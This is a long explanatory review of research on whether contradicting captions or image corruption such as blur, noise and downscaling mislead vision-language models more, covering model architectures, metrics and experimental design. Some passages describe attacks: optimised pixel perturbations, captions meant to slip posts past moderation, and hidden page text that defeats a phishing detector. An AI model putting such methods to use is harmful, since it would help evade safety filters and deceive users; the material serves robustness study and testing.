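# Mismatched captions and corrupted images: which misleads vision-language models more

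## How vision-language models take in an image and a caption

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together or compares one with the other. People use these models to answer questions about photographs and scanned documents, to screen social media posts and, increasingly, to operate web browsers. The models can make errors when blur, noise or a loss of resolution damages the image, or when an intact image comes with text that does not fit it. A mismatch attack deliberately pairs an image with ill-fitting text to cause a wrong answer.

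A sharp photograph of a dog contains all the evidence a model needs to identify the animal, but the caption "a cat on a sofa" supplies a wrong answer. Blurring the same photograph until the ears and muzzle run together, with no caption attached, weakens the evidence for "dog" without adding any for "cat". The model could answer "cat" in either case. Whether the caption can do any harm depends on where text enters the model, which differs considerably between the three main families.

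### Dual encoders

The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a separate text encoder turns text into a vector with the same number of entries. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The model processes the image and text separately and combines them only at the end, in a single number called the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

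To classify a picture, the user writes a list of possible classes and puts each into a template such as "A photo of a {label}". *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the rule for choosing among them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{f(x)\cdot g(p(y_i))}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(p(y_i))\|}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p(y_i)$ is the filled-in template for class $i$, and $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog photo has a similarity of 0.27 to "A photo of a dog" and 0.22 to "A photo of a cat". CLIP then outputs "dog". To get probabilities, the model first multiplies the similarities by a factor learned in training. If that factor is 100, the gap grows from 0.05 to 5, and "dog" is about 148 times as probable as "cat" ($e^5 \approx 148$).

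This procedure normally doesn't use the false caption "a cat on a sofa". The only texts are the class names, and *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes their vectors as static classification weights, the same for every picture. An attacker could add the false caption to the list as another class, but a low similarity to the dog photo would then be the correct result. Blur, however, directly moves the image vector while the class vectors stay where they are, and the answer changes once the gap of 0.05 has closed.

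Text can also reach CLIP through the image, if someone writes it into the scene. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work that attacked CLIP with patches of text in this way. CLIP's image encoder processes these words as pixels.

### Fusion classifiers

A fusion classifier takes an image and a text as one item and gives the pair a single label. A standard test case is the Hateful Memes dataset, where the label is "hateful" or "non-hateful" and depends on how the picture and the words on it interact. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, attacked six classifiers for this task and sorted them by the point at which image and text come together:

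- In late fusion, one network condenses the picture into a vector and another condenses the text. The classifier averages the two vectors, and a small network predicts the label from the average.
- Mid fusion works the same way up to the last step, where the classifier lays the two vectors end to end instead of averaging them.
- In early fusion there is no separate summary of the text. The word tokens go straight into a transformer together with the image features, which a conversion step has put into the same format, so every layer can relate single words to parts of the picture.

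In theory, the way a model combines image and text should affect how it handles a false caption. If a late-fusion classifier averages its two vectors, the prediction network receives a vector halfway between "dog" and "cat" and can't tell which came from the photo. If the classifier concatenates the vectors instead, the network could learn to detect the disagreement, and an early-fusion transformer has the most opportunity to do so. Evtimov and colleagues found no such advantage for early fusion, but their attacks used altered pixels and garbled spelling, not captions that contradicted the image.

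With fusion classifiers, unlike in the dog photo example, a new caption can also change the correct answer, because the text is part of what the classifier has to label. The Hateful Memes dataset deliberately includes hateful memes whose pictures were replaced by hand so that the same words became harmless. Evtimov and colleagues counted 483 memes in the test set with a counterpart that has identical text and the opposite label. Swapping captions at random in such a dataset therefore causes some correct answers to be counted as errors.

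### Generative models

A generative vision-language model is built around a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented as a vector. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes vectors for them, and a further step projects these vectors into the format of the text tokens. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes this process in PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. The SigLIP encoder processes the image, the model joins the resulting image tokens to the text tokens, and the language model Gemma generates a text reply from the combined sequence.

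The caption is part of the prompt. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) built prompts very close to the opening example, pairing a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". Their template gives the image, the caption, the question, a list of five possible answers that always includes both the pictured class and the captioned one, and finally an instruction to reply with a word or short phrase.

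In that sequence, the question and the caption are both ordinary text tokens, and nothing in the format marks the question as something to act on or the caption as something to perhaps doubt. CLIP has no slot for a false caption, but here one sits right next to the image. If the model treats the caption differently from the question, the difference comes from its training or from the wording around them. For example, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, put a sentence before the text to warn the model that the text might contain mistakes.

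### Kinds of caption

Deng and colleagues distinguish captions by the answer a reader would reach from the text alone. One of their examples pairs a photo of a pizza with a question about which green vegetable is on it. The correct answer is pepper.

A matching caption supports the correct answer. In an example with an image of a pizza, it mentions green pepper slices on one section. A contradicting caption is just as relevant but supports a different answer, in this case broccoli florets. An irrelevant caption, such as a passage about the education of a Kentucky politician, supports no answer.

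The research team had GPT-4o write the matching and contradicting texts in pairs with similar sentence structure, and took the irrelevant texts from Wikipedia. To check that the texts worked as intended, they also tested GPT-4o without the pictures. It correctly answered 90% of questions about everyday photographs from matching text alone, 18% from contradicting text and 19% from irrelevant text. So most, but not all, of the contradicting texts contain a wrong answer.

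Deng and colleagues call their contradicting text "corrupted", although it is fluent and every word is intact. Two other studies damage the text literally. Qiu and colleagues introduced typos, synonyms and changes of style, and discarded any version whose meaning had drifted too far from the original. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, replaced a growing share of the words in a contradicting passage with random ones, which gradually destroys the passage's support for its answer. Neither procedure is designed to add a new rival answer to the text.

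Studies also differ in which answer they count as correct. Barua and colleagues pair a photo of a blue sky with a passage about a grey one and ask what colour the sky is. They treat neither answer as correct, because they want to know whether a model favours the image or the text. The question about the dog does have a correct answer, since it asks what the photo shows. In half of their tests, Hua and colleagues ask what the caption says instead, so the picture becomes the distraction. Under that question, "cat" would be the correct answer.

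### Corruption and optimised perturbation

Changes to the pixels also come in two sorts, which are very different although both are called "attacks". Image corruption does not draw on any knowledge of the model, and can come from a person or a bad camera. Qiu and colleagues used 17 types, including four kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Barua and colleagues used only Gaussian blur, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and varied the blur's width from 2 to 32 pixels.

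An optimised perturbation is the result of a search for a change that makes a particular model fail, or a stand-in for that model. Evtimov and colleagues write the search as

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} L(f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'-x| \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $f$ the model and $L$ a loss that shrinks as the output approaches the label the attacker wants. The limit $\epsilon$ caps how far any pixel may move. The attacker computes which small change to the pixels would lower the loss, makes it, brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the limit, and repeats.

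As a control in the same experiments, random Gaussian noise of the same magnitude changed the classifiers' labels on only 5 to 8% of the memes they had labelled correctly. Noise optimised with full access to the model changed 98% on classifiers whose image features came from a network trained together with the rest of the model. Readers therefore cannot infer the effect of blur from a high error rate under an "image attack" without knowing whether anyone optimised the pixels.

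Evtimov and colleagues rank attackers by their access and skill. The strongest has the complete model, followed by someone with only its training data, someone with only the component that extracts image features, and a skilled outsider who has to practise on other public models. They use random noise to represent the weakest attacker, who has no expertise. Writing a caption that contradicts the image belongs at this lowest level too, since it only requires looking at the picture and writing a sentence. (Text can also be optimised, and the same team searched for character edits that lowered a classifier's confidence.) A false caption is therefore best compared with plain blur or noise, although even this comparison is hard because no common scale relates the strength of a caption to the width of a blur.

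### Who controls the text and who controls the pixels

On social media, the same person usually supplies both the image and the caption. Evtimov and colleagues give the examples of an extremist group trying to get a post past moderation and a marketplace seller disguising a listing for counterfeit goods. Such people can alter both as they like, as long as human readers still understand the message.

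A web page can also contain text that visitors do not see, in alt text (the description of an image that screen readers speak aloud) and elsewhere in the page's code. Some phishing detectors identify the brand that a page displays and then compare the page's address with the brand's official one. Deng and colleagues tested an attack on this check by inserting the line "The official webpage of MobrisPremier", a brand that does not exist, into the code of a page that imitated Adobe. If the model names that brand, there is no official address to compare and the check fails. A phisher has good reason to prefer changing the code to changing the image, because the page must still look like Adobe to its victims.

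Text can also come from people who have no access to the picture. Some systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, so anyone who can place a document in the collection may write the caption.

An outsider often has only partial control over the pixels a model receives. NVIDIA gives the example of an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, where an outsider may control only a banner advertisement in the browser window. When the image comes from a camera, an outsider can change objects in the scene but not the image file. Much bad input involves no attacker. Hua and colleagues list faulty sensors and human data-entry errors among the ordinary causes of conflict between image and text.

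### Measuring the damage

The experiments repeatedly use three measures, which can give quite different numbers for the same event. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 clean photos correctly. An attack then makes 24 of those 80 answers wrong and, by luck, 4 of the 20 wrong answers right, leaving 60 correct.

Accuracy drops 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%. Qiu and colleagues divide the drop by the clean score, which gives 25%. Deng and colleagues report the share of accuracy that remains, here 75%, as normalised accuracy.

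The attack success rate is 30%, because 24 of the 80 originally correct answers became wrong. Evtimov and colleagues chose this measure because their classifiers got only about 60% of the memes right before the attack, so a plain error count would have included many mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

To compute the text preference ratio, Deng and colleagues ask the model each question with the image alone and with the text alone, and keep the questions on which the two answers differ. If the model, given both, follows the text in 45 of 100 such cases, follows the image in 30 and gives a third answer in 25, the ratio is 45/(45+30), or 60%. The calculation excludes the 25 third answers, even though many of them may be wrong. The ratio is also not an error rate, since following a matching caption can correct a misreading of the image.

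It also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. Barua and colleagues avoid this by recording the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. If the caption's answer, "cat", has a probability of 0.6 and "dog" has 0.2, the log-odds in favour of the caption are log 3, or about 1.1. Log-odds of zero mean the two answers are equally likely.

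## What a fair comparison with image corruption requires

Accuracy and attack success rate both compare a model's output with the correct answers. In tasks such as hateful meme classification, a new caption can change the correct answer, so a fair comparison requires first defining what counts as an error.

### Labels set by the image and labels set by the pair

In object recognition, the correct label depends only on the image. If a model wrongly answers "cat", the error can therefore go into the same count whether a caption or a blurred photo caused it.

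Whether a meme is hateful depends on its image and text together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020), which introduced the Hateful Memes dataset, illustrates this with a meme that is mean rather than hateful. It shows a skunk with the words "love the way you smell today". The picture and the words are harmless separately but insulting together. Replacing the skunk with roses removes the insult, as does keeping the skunk and changing the text to "skunks have a very particular smell". The paper uses the term "benign confounder" for a minimal change to the image or text that makes a hateful meme non-hateful.

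Suppose an experimenter uses the new skunk sentence as a mismatch attack, and the classifier correctly labels the original meme "mean" and the altered one "harmless". If the experimenter keeps the old label, the second answer counts as an error and the attack as a success. This could distort the results badly, because memes that are hateful only when image and text are combined make up 40% of the dataset's test set. If all of these memes were given harmless replacement captions but kept their old labels, a perfect classifier's measured accuracy would drop from 100% to 60%, even though all its answers were correct.

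The remedy is to have people label the new pairs, but human labeling is slow and imperfect. The annotators of the original dataset spent an average of 27 minutes on each final meme, and a separate group of trained annotators matched the final labels 84.7% of the time.

Memes add another complication because their words appear in the picture as well as in the text field. Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, trained separate classifiers on CLIP's image and text encoders. The image encoder alone got 74.65% of the memes right and the text encoder alone 63.50%. The team attributes this to the image encoder's ability to pick up the printed words. An experimenter who changes only the text field therefore gives the classifier two captions, the new one as text and the old one in the image. Blurring the meme damages the printed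 words as well as the rest of the picture.

In visual entailment, the task of deciding whether a picture supports a sentence, the correct label also depends on both the picture and the sentence. In an example from *VEglue* (2024), the sentence mentions a boy and a girl. The correct label is "entailment" for a photo of both children and "contradiction" for a photo of only a boy. If the sentence adds that the children are waiting for their father, the label becomes "neutral", because the photo can't show whether that is true. Even blur can change the correct label. If it hides the girl completely, the photo no longer shows whether she is there, and "neutral" becomes a reasonable label.

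For out-of-context news photos, the classifier's task is to detect the mismatch. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) presents a dataset in which every caption appears twice, once with its own photo, labeled "pristine", and once with a different real photo that an automatic search selected as a convincing match, labeled "falsified". An attacker who swaps the photo succeeds only if the classifier labels the new pair pristine.

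Captions and blur are easiest to compare when the image determines the correct label, but even then each item needs checking. When Barua and colleagues showed four models clean images without any passage, the log-odds favoured the image's answer over the conflicting passage's answer for 69% to 91% of items, depending on the model and dataset. On the remaining items, a later answer that agrees with the passage is weak evidence that the passage caused the error. The attack success rate avoids most of this problem because it covers only items the model answered correctly before the attack.

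### How much blur equals one false caption

An experimenter can set a Gaussian blur to any width, but most studies either include a contradicting caption or leave it out. The experimenter can therefore easily make either the caption or the blur look more misleading by choosing a convenient width.

Even two kinds of image damage are hard to match in severity. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of medical models, applies noise and blur in 15 steps from a clean image to a black one, but states that a given step is not equally severe for both. Blur widths also can't be compared directly across studies, because a blur of 8 pixels can ruin a thumbnail and hardly affect a large scan. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, resize every image to 640 pixels on its longer side before they blur it. Barua and colleagues resize all images to about the same number of pixels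 as a 525 by 525 square, while the medical study blurs images at their original size.

Human error rates can be used to match one image corruption to another, but not to match a corruption to a mismatched caption. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, scale corruption by its effect on what people perceive, and find that some types affect people in similar ways. An experimenter could use such data to set blur and noise to levels at which people make equally many errors. But someone who looks at a sharp photo of a dog will almost certainly say "dog" whatever the caption says, so the caption's severity for people is close to zero and only an unnoticeable blur would match it. Human accuracy is still useful for setting an upper limit on blur, since a model's failure to recognise the dog is not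 very informative if people can't recognise it either.

Another option is to measure full dose-response curves, with accuracy at every blur width and several caption strengths. Captions can be graded by strength with some effort. Barua and colleagues had a language model write five progressively weaker versions of each conflicting passage. For a question about the brand of a man's skis, the original passage says that the name "Rossignol" is clearly visible. The first two weaker versions describe the name as faintly visible and then only partly legible. The next two replace it with a reference to a well-known French brand and then a rumour about a European manufacturer. The last version has no information about the brand.

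The two curves show which blur width, if any, lowers accuracy as much as the full-strength caption. They don't put the individual steps on a common scale, because there is no reason the third version of a passage should correspond to a blur of 8 pixels.

Researchers can compare image and text damage on a common scale by measuring how well a model answers from each input alone. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers and damaged one of the two at a time. Images and text each had four damage levels, but the same level number did not guarantee equal damage. The team therefore tested each model on the damaged input alone, recorded how much accuracy it lost at each level, and calculated how far its preference between image and text shifted per unit of lost accuracy. On questions about charts, all six models' preferences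 had shifted more when the image was damaged than when the text was. This difference remained after the adjustment, so unequal damage is unlikely to explain it.

Barua and colleagues, and Basavaraj and Chandel, measure this evidence in log-odds instead of accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sharp photo alone moves the log-odds by 3 towards "dog" and away from "cat", and that blur reduces this to 1. A caption is as strong as the blur if, without a photo, it moves the log-odds by 2 towards "cat". If the model starts with no preference and simply adds up the evidence, it ends at 1 in favour of "dog" under either attack. If adding the caption to the sharp photo lowers the log-odds by more than 2, the model gives text more weight than image evidence of equal strength.

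Equal evidence is therefore the best basis for studying fusion. It is less useful to someone who runs a content filter and wants to know which attack will cause more errors, because real captions and real blur aren't matched in strength. The full curves are better for that purpose, provided they cover the captions and image quality the filter receives.

### Why a caption can push accuracy below chance

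There is an argument that a false caption can do a kind of damage that blur normally can't. Imagine a test with equal numbers of photos of dogs, cats, horses and sheep, on which a model gets 95% right when the photos are clean and must always name one of the four animals. The argument has four premises:

1. Corruption removes evidence for the right answer without adding any for a particular wrong one.
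2. Without usable evidence from the image, the model's answer depends on the text and on its prior. If the question contains no hint, the answers have no connection to the photos and accuracy is 25%. This is true even of a model that always answers "dog", because a quarter of the photos show dogs.
3. A contradicting caption adds evidence for one particular wrong answer.
4. The model gives this evidence enough weight to override a clear image, at least some of the time.

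If all four hold, increasing blur moves accuracy towards 25%, while mismatched captions can move it towards 0%, because a model that always followed the caption would get every photo wrong.

This argument concerns the lowest possible score and is a poor guide to the usual damage. If the model follows the caption on a share $f$ of the photos and keeps its old accuracy on the rest, it gets $0.95 \times (1-f)$ right. If it follows the caption half of the time, its accuracy is 47.5%, well above the 25% it would get from completely black images. The caption does more harm than a blackout only if the model follows it on more than about 74% of the photos.

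The premise most open to doubt is that corruption favours no particular wrong answer. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that, as images get worse, networks' answers concentrate on certain classes while people's stay spread over all of them. On a balanced test, this concentration alone does not push overall accuracy below 25%, since the model that always answers "dog" still scores 25%. Accuracy on a single class can fall lower, however. If a model labels every blurred animal "dog", its accuracy on the cat photos is 0% even without a caption. Overall accuracy could also fall below chance if a moderate blur made dogs look like cats and cats look like dogs.

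The 25% floor also holds only if the question contains no hints. In *Visual Entailment* (2019), a model given only the sentence chose the correct label out of three about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Experimenters therefore have to measure the floor for each task.

For open questions, such as what number is on an invoice, chance accuracy is close to zero, so a model can't score noticeably below chance. The wrong answers are then more informative than the score. A model shown a blurred image should give assorted wrong numbers, while a model given a false caption should mostly repeat the number in the caption.

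### The crossed design and its controls

A sound study would show the same photos with the same question under eight conditions, pairing each of four caption settings with both a clean and a degraded image. It would repeat the four degraded-image conditions for each kind and level of corruption.

| Caption | With a clean image | With a degraded image |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rules out items that the model could never answer | Measures the damage from corruption alone |
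| Matching | Rules out that the model ignores all added text | Tests whether correct text can make up for the damaged image |
| Irrelevant | Rules out that extra words as such cause the errors | Rules out that any text at all misleads the model once the image is weak |
| Contradicting | Measures the damage from the caption alone | Tests whether the two kinds of damage compound |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one of the models that Deng and colleagues tested, answered 79.45% of questions about everyday photos correctly without added text and 79.43% with an unrelated Wikipedia passage, so extra words alone can't explain its errors under contradicting captions. Matching captions raised its accuracy to 92.32%. A model that ignored all added text would look very robust against false captions, and only its failure to improve with matching captions would show that it ignored useful text too.

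The choice of baseline also matters. Basavaraj and Chandel report that their four models abandoned between 35% and 71% of their correct answers when the accompanying document made a false claim. But the models had given those correct answers with both the image and a correct document, and may have taken some of them from the document. The drop therefore combines the loss of a helpful text with the harm from a false one. Comparing the false-document condition with the image-only condition, which they also ran, would isolate the harm.

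Their design includes a control that the eight conditions lack: each item with an image of A and a document claiming B has a partner with an image of B and a document claiming A. A model that answers "cat" to both a dog photo with a cat caption and a cat photo with a dog caption may simply favour "cat". The four models gave the same answer both times in 28% to 41% of pairs. Without the pairing, researchers would have counted "cat" as following the caption for the dog photo, or as following the image for the cat photo.

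Testing a model with a blank image measures what it can do from the text and its prior. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black image, because some models don't accept a prompt without an image, and also mixes photos with random noise until only noise remains. Neither the black image nor the pure noise contains any information about the original photo, so any difference between a model's scores on them comes from how it reacts to unusual input, not from the lost evidence.

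Of the existing studies, Basavaraj and Chandel's comes closest to the full design. They tested correct, false and absent documents with both sharp and blurred images, using one set of 2,000 items. Their preprint doesn't test irrelevant documents, pixel noise or resizing as a form of damage, and it covers four open generative models with at most 8 billion parameters. No known study tests all eight conditions with blur, noise and resizing on a single model, so the comparison has to combine experiments that each cover part of the design.

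## Blur, noise and resizing without a misleading caption

How much harm a corruption does on its own depends on whether it destroys details the task needs. A blur that makes an invoice unreadable can still leave a dog in a photo recognisable.

### What each corruption does to the image

Gaussian blur removes fine detail because every pixel takes on some of its neighbours' colour. The loss is easiest to calculate for a pattern of stripes. If the stripes repeat every $\lambda$ pixels and the blur has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, the share of their contrast that survives is

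$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

After a blur with $\sigma = 2.5$, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 0.1% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep about 93%. The strokes of small print are similar in scale to the narrow stripes, and the body and legs of a large dog to the wide ones. Reading also leaves less room for error, because a 3 and an 8 differ by only two short strokes and an invoice has only one correct total. A model can still recognise a dog from its outline when the fur and whiskers are no longer visible.

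Noise adds false detail. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel's brightness, and shot noise imitates the grain of a photo taken in dim light. Over a larger area, these random amounts mostly cancel out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the average brightness of a patch of 14 by 14 pixels typically shifts by only about 0.007 ($0.1/\sqrt{196}$). The patch keeps its overall shade, but speckle covers its edges and texture.

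Downscaling discards pixels before the model cuts the image into patches. Many image encoders work at a fixed input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. If software shrinks a scanned page from 2,000 pixels across to 224, letters 30 pixels high end up about 3 pixels high, and no later step can recover them. (This plain loss of detail is different from an image-scaling attack, in which someone arranges the pixels of a large image so that a different picture appears after rescaling.)

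Blur and downscaling both act as low-pass filters, which keep coarse patterns and remove fine ones. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested both on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, as it sorted pictures into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "car". Most of the pictures already had some other distortion, and accuracy before filtering was 78%. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again removed more than 90% of the pixels but lowered accuracy only to 75%. A blur with $\sigma = 2.5$ lowered it to 72%.

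### Early benchmarks

Qiu and colleagues tested 12 models with their 17 kinds of image damage and 16 kinds of text damage. The tasks included matching photos with captions, judging whether a photo supports a sentence, and writing captions. The models were more sensitive to changes in the image than to changes in the text. Zoom blur, which overlays a picture with slightly enlarged copies of itself, did the most harm. Among the text changes, edits to single characters did more harm than changes to words or style. In one example, a captioning model described a damaged photo of a tabby kitten as a woman or a dog.

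This does not settle whether images or text mislead models more, because the team's check for changes in meaning deliberately excluded mismatched captions. One altered sentence describes a bowl "filled witj apples", which gives a model no reason to answer "oranges". *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) uses a similar design, damaging text by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing characters.

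CLIP can lose much of its accuracy under severe noise. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model classified 90.1% of the clean photos correctly, but only 37.92% under Gaussian noise at the highest of five severities.

The small size of the photos probably made the noise more harmful. A CIFAR photo is 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging it to CLIP's input size of 224 by 224 turns each noisy pixel into a 7 by 7 block. A 16 by 16 patch covers only about five of the original pixels, too few for the noise to cancel out. But CLIP also did badly on larger photos. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its accuracy fell from 67.7% to an average of 24.51% across 15 corruptions at the highest severity.

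Maharana and colleagues also tried other templates for the class names, and accuracy hardly changed. This fits the dual-encoder design, since the text encoder receives no information about the damage to the image.

### Blur, noise and resolution in 2026

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, probably because the results are averaged over mild and strong settings. On ImageNet, defocus blur, which imitates a badly focused lens, lowered the model's accuracy by 8.3 percentage points from 68.4% on clean images. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowered it by 9.4 points, and Gaussian noise by 2.4. On Food101, a set of photos of dishes, the same three corruptions reduced accuracy from 92.0% by 10.3, 9.1 and 5.4 points, respectively. The study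 did not test resizing.

The same team also measured how far corruption moves CLIP's image vector. They computed the vectors of several corrupted versions of each image and found the smallest ball that contains them all. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the ball's radius grew. This supports the explanation that corruption causes errors by moving the image vector while the class vectors stay fixed.

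*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports separate results for blur, noise and resolution in generative models. It tests 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters under 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severities. The questions come from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which asks university-level questions with ten possible answers. Nine of the models answered without writing out their reasoning first, and scored 85% to 91% on clean MMBench images. The table shows how many percentage points each model family lost on MMBench at the highest severity.

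| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Glass blur | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Downsampling (scale 0.15) | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Upsampling (scale 6) | 28.6 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |

The rows are not matched in severity, so the table can't show whether blur is inherently worse than noise. Which is worse could also depend on the model, since shot noise reduced Gemma 3's performance more than twice as much as Qwen3-VL's, while zoom blur reduced both by similar amounts.

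Ordinary Gaussian blur was not among the five most harmful corruptions for any of the nine models, at any severity, on either benchmark. But its radius reached only 2.5 pixels, compared with 32 pixels for the strongest blur in Barua and colleagues' experiments on conflicting passages.

The large losses from upsampling are harder to interpret. Enlarging a picture doesn't discard anything by itself, so the harm must come from a later step or from the way the model handles the enlarged version. Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation, the calculation of new pixels from old ones, creates patterns within the patches that the image encoder didn't encounter in training, but they didn't test this directly. They also report losses of about 7 points from mirroring pictures, but they kept the original answers even though mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

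Glass blur at its lowest severity, which people can barely see, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. For Qwen3-VL, the loss from glass blur shrank from 7.0 points at the lowest severity to 4.1 at the highest. The higher settings smooth the picture more, which may hide the jagged edges that glass blur creates by shuffling pixels. In an earlier benchmark, Qiu and colleagues found glass blur to be one of the two mildest corruptions for matching photos with captions, so the ranking of corruptions on one task doesn't reliably predict their ranking on another.

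Neither MMBench nor MMMU-Pro has a dedicated test of document reading. The nearest category on MMBench covers structured material such as charts, and the models lost an average of 4.8 points on it across all corruptions. They lost slightly more, 5.3 points, on questions about image style. These averages include many harmless corruptions, so they can't show how quickly reading fails as blur increases.

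### Corruption also favours certain wrong answers

Blur and noise make some wrong classes more likely than others. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared image classifiers with people on distorted pictures from 16 classes. For each pair of classes, they checked whether one confusion was more common than its reverse. For example, if a network labels 20% of cats "dog" but 6% of dogs "cat", the gap is 14 percentage points.

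People showed such a gap in 71% of pairs, but it averaged only about 4 points. The networks showed one in 54% of pairs, averaging about 14 points. The networks' errors were concentrated in a few classes, which they wrongly assigned to pictures from several others. Three of the standard networks made these lopsided errors even though their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

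Training on distorted pictures only partly removed the difference. In two groups of specially trained networks, the average gap shrank to 3 points or less, below the human figure, but the gaps still covered only 50% and 58% of pairs. Most of the networks in the study were older image classifiers with no text input. In a further test, 15 newer architectures, including the transformers that many vision-language models use as image encoders, again made more lopsided errors overall than people did.

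A generative model can also give a specific wrong answer. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows how captions from LLaVA, an open model, changed as glass blur increased. With one image encoder, the model first described "a table with a vase of flowers on it". At the third of five severities it described a room with a window, and at the fifth a window with a person's reflection. This is only one picture, but the mistake is more specific than a loss of detail would suggest. Perhaps the model mistook the frosted-glass effect for a pane of glass.

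A false caption such as "a cat on a sofa" gives an attacker more control than blurring the photo, because the attacker can choose which wrong answer to suggest instead of accepting whichever class the model predicts.

### When blur makes errors more human

Wolff and colleagues set out to study how closely a model's behaviour resembles that of people, and found that the same blur that cost OpenCLIP 6 points of accuracy also brought its errors closer to human ones. They measured this with error consistency, which asks whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracy alone would predict:

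$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would match on 68% of pictures by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). If they match on 77%, $\kappa$ is about 0.28.

Blurring the pictures with $\sigma = 2.5$ raised OpenCLIP's similarity score with people from its unfiltered level to 0.37, and shrinking them to 64 by 64 pixels raised it to 0.35. The average score between two people was 0.43. Stronger filtering eventually made the model less like people again.

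Blur also changed which features OpenCLIP relied on. The test includes pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with a bear's fur. When the model chose one of the two objects, it followed the shape 60% of the time on sharp pictures and 96% on blurred ones. People also followed the shape 96% of the time. Blur removes most of the texture, so the model has to rely on the outline.

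Wolff and colleagues attribute the match to the human eye and early visual system, which also filter out fine detail. Participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and the best blur for the model closely resembled the filtering in human vision at such short exposures. With more time, people would see more detail and make fewer mistakes, so the same blur might not match them as well. The blur does reduce accuracy, but part of the loss comes from removing texture that people hardly used.

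### No image at all

The most extreme corruption is removing the image. *Mirage*, a Stanford University study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from six visual benchmarks without supplying the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they reached with images. This share ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical ones near the top.

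These percentages include lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 31% of its accuracy. But random guessing can't explain most of the result, because the questions contain many clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and radiologists.

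The wording of the prompt matters too. In the main test, the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, and the models often described one anyway. When the team told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped markedly. The same questions can therefore produce different baselines for how well a model does without visual evidence.

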